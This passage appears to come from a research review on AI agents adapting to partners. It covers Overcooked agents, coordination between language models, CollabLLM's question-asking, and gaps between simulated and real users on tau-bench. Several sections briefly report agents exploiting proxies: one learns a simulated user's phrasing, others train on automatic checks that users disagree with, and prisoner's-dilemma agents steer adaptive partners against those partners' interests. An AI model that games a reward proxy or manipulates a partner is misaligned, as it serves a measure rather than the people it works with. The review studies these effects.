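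An agent may learn too little about its partner to adapt at all. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) addresses this problem with a method called PACE. During training, a classifier predicts which partner the agent has from a record of their games together, and the agent earns a bonus when the classifier does well. This rewards the agent for acting in ways that reveal who its partner is, even if it loses a few points at first. The bonus starts out about as large as the task reward and shrinks to zero by the end of training.

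All of PACE's training partners keep the same policy throughout. To handle a partner who changes suddenly, PACE clears its record and starts again when its score drops. When a new partner took over in the sixth game of a test, PACE recovered, while the agents it was compared with kept doing worse. But a drop in score is a crude signal, because it could also mean that the person is trying something new that will work once the agent goes along with it.

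*CooT* does not use a classifier. Its agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which reads the last five games with a partner and predicts what a best response to that partner would do next. Its developers trained it on recordings of 36 partners with hidden rewards, each playing with its own best response. The Hanabi agents that adapted by retraining needed thousands or millions of games, whereas CooT leaves its network unchanged and changes only which games it reads. With unfamiliar simulated partners, it improved over about the first 15 games. After a switch between partners with different preferences, it took one to six games to recover. It performed worse when it read more than five games, probably because the older ones no longer reflected the current pattern of play.

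In a study with 36 people, each participant played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. CooT averaged 63.5 points, the maximum-entropy agent 53.0, a clone of the best responses 51.0, and a Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent 40.5. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner, but participants rated it only slightly more adaptive than the maximum-entropy agent, at 3.1 compared with 2.9. The scores are averages over the eight games, so they do not show how much CooT improved over successive games with the same person.

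TALENTS, introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), adjusts within a single game. It learns codes for styles of play as GAMMA does, then groups them into clusters, each representing a strategy, and trains one agent with partners generated from every cluster. The agent knows the partner's cluster during training but has to infer it during play. After each move, it updates the weight w of every cluster c by

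w′(c) = (1 − α) × w(c) p(c)^η / Σⱼ w(j) p(j)^η + α / K,

where p(c) is the probability that cluster c gave to the partner's move, K is the number of clusters, and η controls the speed of learning. Here α is the share of the total weight that the agent spreads evenly over all clusters at every step. The agent responds to the cluster with the highest weight.

With η at 1 and α at 0, this is Bayes' rule, which can make the agent so certain of one cluster that it responds too slowly when its partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, each of which gives its own most likely move a probability of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. After 20 moves that favour the first cluster, it takes 20 that favour the second before Bayes' rule makes the two equally likely again. With α at 0.1, two moves are enough to make the second cluster more likely. However, a couple of mistakes by a partner whose strategy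 hasn't changed can then also lead the agent to adapt to the wrong strategy.

In a test of TALENTS, 119 people each played three four-minute games in one kitchen. They scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with a GAMMA agent or a plain best-response agent. They also trusted TALENTS more than the plain best-response agent and found it more fluent to work with.

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) divides the agent's behaviour into five or six skills and trains a second policy to choose among them during the game. A bonus for acting differently under each skill keeps the skills distinct. In a study with 24 people, this agent averaged more points than an earlier skill-switching agent in all five of the 2019 kitchens, but that study did not include a plain best response for comparison.

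### Where a plain best response did better

An agent that infers its partner's strategy has more to learn, and its inferences can be wrong. In simulation, TALENTS scored lower than a plain best-response agent in a version of Forced Coordination, whichever population supplied the training partners. The table compares average scores in that layout and in a ring-shaped kitchen.

| Training population | Forced Coordination: TALENTS | Forced Coordination: best response | Ring: TALENTS | Ring: best response |
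|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 34 | 56 | 596 | 289 |
| Maximum entropy | 37 | 50 | 568 | 336 |
| Partners with their own preferences | 57 | 79 | 648 | 640 |

The TALENTS paper suggests that the jobs in Forced Coordination are so clearly divided that there is little to infer. It also notes that many of the generated partners were unhelpful. Neither cook can make soup alone in this kitchen, so an agent paired with an unhelpful partner earns almost no reward and learns slowly. TALENTS made this worse by practising more often with partners it scored badly with.

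The results from the ring-shaped kitchen suggest that the right training partners can provide much of the benefit of explicit inference. TALENTS scored about twice as much as the best response when both used the Fictitious Co-Play population. When trained with partners that had their own preferences, the best response more than doubled its score and nearly matched TALENTS. The test partners also had such preferences, so this population closely resembled them.

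CooT's results show a similar pattern. With simulated partners, the plain best response from Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored slightly higher than CooT in Coordination Ring (41 points to 38) and Asymmetric Advantages (134 to 129), although these gaps are within the variation between training runs. The cooks in Asymmetric Advantages can work almost independently, so an agent gains little from knowing its partner's habits. CooT scored much higher in a ring-shaped kitchen with several recipes (46 to 29) and in a kitchen called Bothway Coordination (102 to 55). But in Bothway Coordination, the clone of the best responses, which had no record of earlier games, scored 99. Most of CooT's gain there therefore came from copying good responses rather than from remembering the partner.

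PACE did worse than Hidden-Utility Self-Play in all five kitchens, averaging 36 points against 56. The CooT paper suggests that learning to identify the training partners may prepare the agent poorly for a partner unlike any of them, and that training the classifier alongside the agent may make learning unstable.

### Who does the adapting

When a person and an agent score better together over several games, an experimenter could secretly clear the agent's memory to find out which of them learned. If the score falls back to its starting level, the improvement depended on what the agent remembered. If the score stays the same, the person has learned to work with the agent.

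A simpler approach is to use an agent that cannot learn between games, so that any lasting change must begin with the person. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, did this to demonstrate new software for running such experiments. They trained an agent by self-play in a copy of Cramped Room and recruited 29 people on Mechanical Turk to play 20 games each with it. After excluding people who were inactive or left the page, they kept data from 23. Another 18 pairs of people played together for comparison.

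The pairs of people improved steadily, while teams of a person and the agent showed no significant change in score. In these mixed teams, however, the people delivered a growing share of the soups. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people came to prefer delivering soup to putting onions in the pot. This does not necessarily mean that they took on more of the work, since they may also have fetched fewer onions.

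McDonald and Gonzalez think that people probably did get better at the game, but that their progress hardly affected the score because the agent could do most of the cooking alone. They present the study as a proof of concept. It used a small sample and a single easy kitchen, so it does not establish how often people rearrange their work around an agent in this way. In a kitchen where the agent needed help, the same adjustments might have raised the score, and the agent might then have seemed to be adapting to the people.

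## Language-model agents and simulated users

Unlike an agent that learns Overcooked from scratch, a language model starts with habits learned from a large amount of human writing, and it can talk to its partner. In principle, it needs less practice with strangers, because partners who might interpret a signal differently can agree on what it means.

Many language models work as assistants to users whose goals they cannot observe. Training an assistant on whole conversations requires someone to reply to it, so developers often have another language model play the user. This simulated user serves as a training partner, like the simulated cooks in Overcooked, and developers often keep its weights fixed while the assistant learns.

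### A maze split between two models

*The Collaboration Gap* tested how well 32 language models cooperate without extra training for the task. The models solved mazes on a six-by-six grid under three conditions:

- alone, with the full map
- alone, with two copies of the map that each hid about half the squares
- in conversation with a partner, with each partner holding one of the two copies

Partners had to agree on each move and could take only one step at a time. They had up to 50 turns, and nobody told them how to describe the maze. The score was

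(a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still left to the goal. A solved maze scores 1, and a pair that ends up further from the goal than it started scores below 0.

About half the models solved nearly every maze when given the full map. Splitting the map in two significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models. Almost every model scored lower when it worked with a copy of itself, although the pair had the same information as one model with both maps. Scores seemed to drop most for small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them).

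In a game between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was not obvious at once. Reinforcement learning agents rarely have this problem with their own copies because they develop a shared code in training, whereas two copies of a language model have to agree on one during the conversation. Human writing contains both ways of giving coordinates, so a model trained on it still can't tell in advance which one its partner is using.

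The opening message made a large difference. The pair scored 0.77 when OpenAI's o3 opened and 0.62 when the weaker gpt-4.1-mini did. o3 began by proposing a coordinate system and asking for the missing squares, while gpt-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. In one example where gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its looser style and stopped trying to establish the whole map. This probably lowered the shared score, so matching a partner's behaviour is not always adaptation.

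The researchers also had o3 start conversations before a weaker model took over. A single opening message from o3 closed much of the gap. Bringing o3 in later helped less, especially after the weaker models had talked for a while. The weaker models could follow a good shared description, so much of the loss seems to come from failing to agree on one.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones still have related problems. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* finds that frontier models struggle even in minimal games, largely because they don't understand the coordination problem well or reason well about their partner's beliefs. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best model scored 17.5 per cent on a coordination measure in the hardest setting, about the same as agents trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps (17.6 per cent).

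The difficulty also depends on the partner. In Biswas and colleagues' salad kitchens, the language-model agent succeeded in every game with partners that did not adapt, but failed some games with partners that did.

### CollabLLM: learning to ask

Ordinary training rewards a language model for each reply separately, which favours answering at once over asking what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply for the conversation it was likely to lead to. For a reply m to a conversation h with a user whose goal is g, the reward is

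E[R(h, m, f; g)],

where f stands for the possible turns that follow. The score of a whole conversation is

R = success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement.

Success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference solution for the user's goal. Length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty per token. A separate language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

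This reward was estimated by having GPT-4o-mini play a user who knew the goal and continue the conversation for a few turns. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation. As in an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's hidden goal, so asking a question can earn more reward than answering immediately.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on writing, programming and mathematics tasks. When a simulated user asked for a program to split text into words, the original model assumed it should also convert everything to lower case and delete common words. The trained model asked about the user's preferences first, and its program passed the tests.

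The researchers then had 201 people on Mechanical Turk each write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant. The assistant was the original model, the original model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. Among CollabLLM's users, 57 per cent rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39 per cent of the original model's users.

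In the comments, one person complained that the original model agreed with almost everything and that there was no discussion. Another found that the model instructed to ask questions kept repeating the same ones. CollabLLM users finished 15.6 per cent faster than people using that model, so training apparently taught CollabLLM more than to ask questions at every opportunity.

CollabLLM became more likely to ask questions in general. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but also on 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10 per cent. It was trained with only one model as the simulated user, and the study with people included no assistant trained with a different simulator. The study therefore supports training with a simulated user, but it cannot show whether training with more varied simulated users would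 have helped.

### How closely simulated users match people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop by looking up and changing records. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

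Simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave more information up front and were less likely to make accusations when something went wrong. They were also more alike in style. Short messages made up 29 per cent of those people sent and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, while polite messages made up 15 per cent and 49 per cent respectively. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on these findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

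Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report an even larger gap on the same test. The success rate was 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when three leading models played the customers and 63.6 per cent with people. They name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their human figure is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If it comes from the earlier study, some of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

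An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) chose 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, so the simulated success rates were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, an average of 50. With people in the United States as customers, the same agent averaged 45.2 per cent. The averages differ by only 4.8 points, but the typical error at a given level was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8 per cent of conversations on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0 per cent on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent.

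Chance may explain part of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in five would fail all five attempts about a third of the time, and the task would count as impossible. Chance does not explain the overestimate on the moderate tasks.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The typical error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the latter group. Changing only the model that played the customer could move the same agent's success rate by almost 9 points across the full set of shop tasks.

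Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models choose to rely on an AI's answers as often as people do. In an earlier experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu gave language models the same 90 questions and compared their choices with the published human rates for five subjects and three degrees of certainty. People relied on confident answers about college mathematics 90 per cent of the time. One model did so 5 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent.

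The most accurate model was wrong by 22.5 points on average. It misjudged the differences between subjects by 8.3 points, while two groups of people would be expected to differ by about 3.5. Assuming the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. These were open models from 2024, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which questions went with which degree of certainty, so the result does not rule out better stand-ins for people.

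A language model playing a customer is often more patient and better organised than a real customer, so it makes agents look better than they would with people. Human proxies in games tend to make agents look worse. In a cooking game, proxies trained to imitate human players got stuck and could not learn to work around an agent's habits, so some agents did worse with them than with people. An agent trained with either kind of simulated partner can learn to exploit habits that people do not have.

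The score may be wrong too. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the τ-bench conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. More realistic simulated customers would not correct this, because an agent trained on that check would still learn from a reward that often differs from its users' judgements.

### Changing the simulated user during training

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. A second version began with a real person's opening message, and a third received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth simulator was the same language model after further training on messages people had written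 to chatbots.

The researchers compared each trained assistant with the untrained one on a benchmark of real requests. They also paired the assistants with a new simulator, trained on a separate set of human messages, and scored the conversations from 0 to 100. Finally, 283 people compared two of the trained assistants and the untrained one on writing tasks.

| Simulated user in training | Wins over the untrained assistant, benchmark | Wins over the untrained assistant, people | Score with the new simulator |
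|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | not tested | 74.7 |
| Role-playing model, random personas | 61.3% | not tested | 76.8 |
| Model trained on human messages | 68.4% | 58.1% | 82.8 |

Training with the plain role-playing model gave no detectable benefit with people. Personas helped a little with the new simulator, but on the benchmark the persona-trained assistant won 51.0 per cent of its comparisons with the one trained on real opening messages, which is within the margin of error. Training the simulator on human messages helped much more. Suh and colleagues suggest that this simulator may also have been more varied, so its advantage could come from realism, variety or both.

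Zeng, Lu and colleagues (*LOGIGEN*, 2026) came closer to changing variety alone. They trained two customer-service agents with the same simulated user but set the user's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, to 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The agent trained with the more predictable user, at 0.1, earned more reward in training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, this agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it.

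The agent trained with the predictable user had apparently learned to exploit that user's phrasing. A higher temperature prevents this by exposing the agent to more situations, much as the random actions in E3T do. But it varies what the user writes more than what the user wants, and the experiment does not show that the agent learned to treat different users differently. Zeng and colleagues did not test either agent with people.

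Other studies changed the realism and variety of simulated users together. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used an automated search to write a program that generates personas. The search favoured personas that resembled real people and covered the range of human behaviour. Training with these personas increased an agent's success with people by 23 per cent compared with training with the default simulator. Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulated user did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

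None of these studies trained one version of an assistant with varied simulated users and another with uniform but equally realistic ones, then tested both versions with people. The effect of partner variety on how well language models work with people is therefore still unknown.

An experiment with much smaller networks gives clearer evidence that training with varied partners can teach agents to adapt. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against simple programs, without being told which kind of player they faced. Each program had its own probabilities of cooperating,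 which depended on what happened in the previous round.

These agents learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, although they also missed some initial training on games between the programs. Agents that met the full mix of players but knew each one's identity or strategy in advance also defected. Variety therefore led to cooperation only when the agents had to work out whom they were playing.

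Agents trained only with the programs learned to find a good response to each one within a single game, which also made them exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself. Two such exploiters moved each other towards cooperation when they trained together. Because players in this game have separate rewards, a partner can gain by steering an adaptive agent against the agent's interests, which cannot happen when both receive the same reward.
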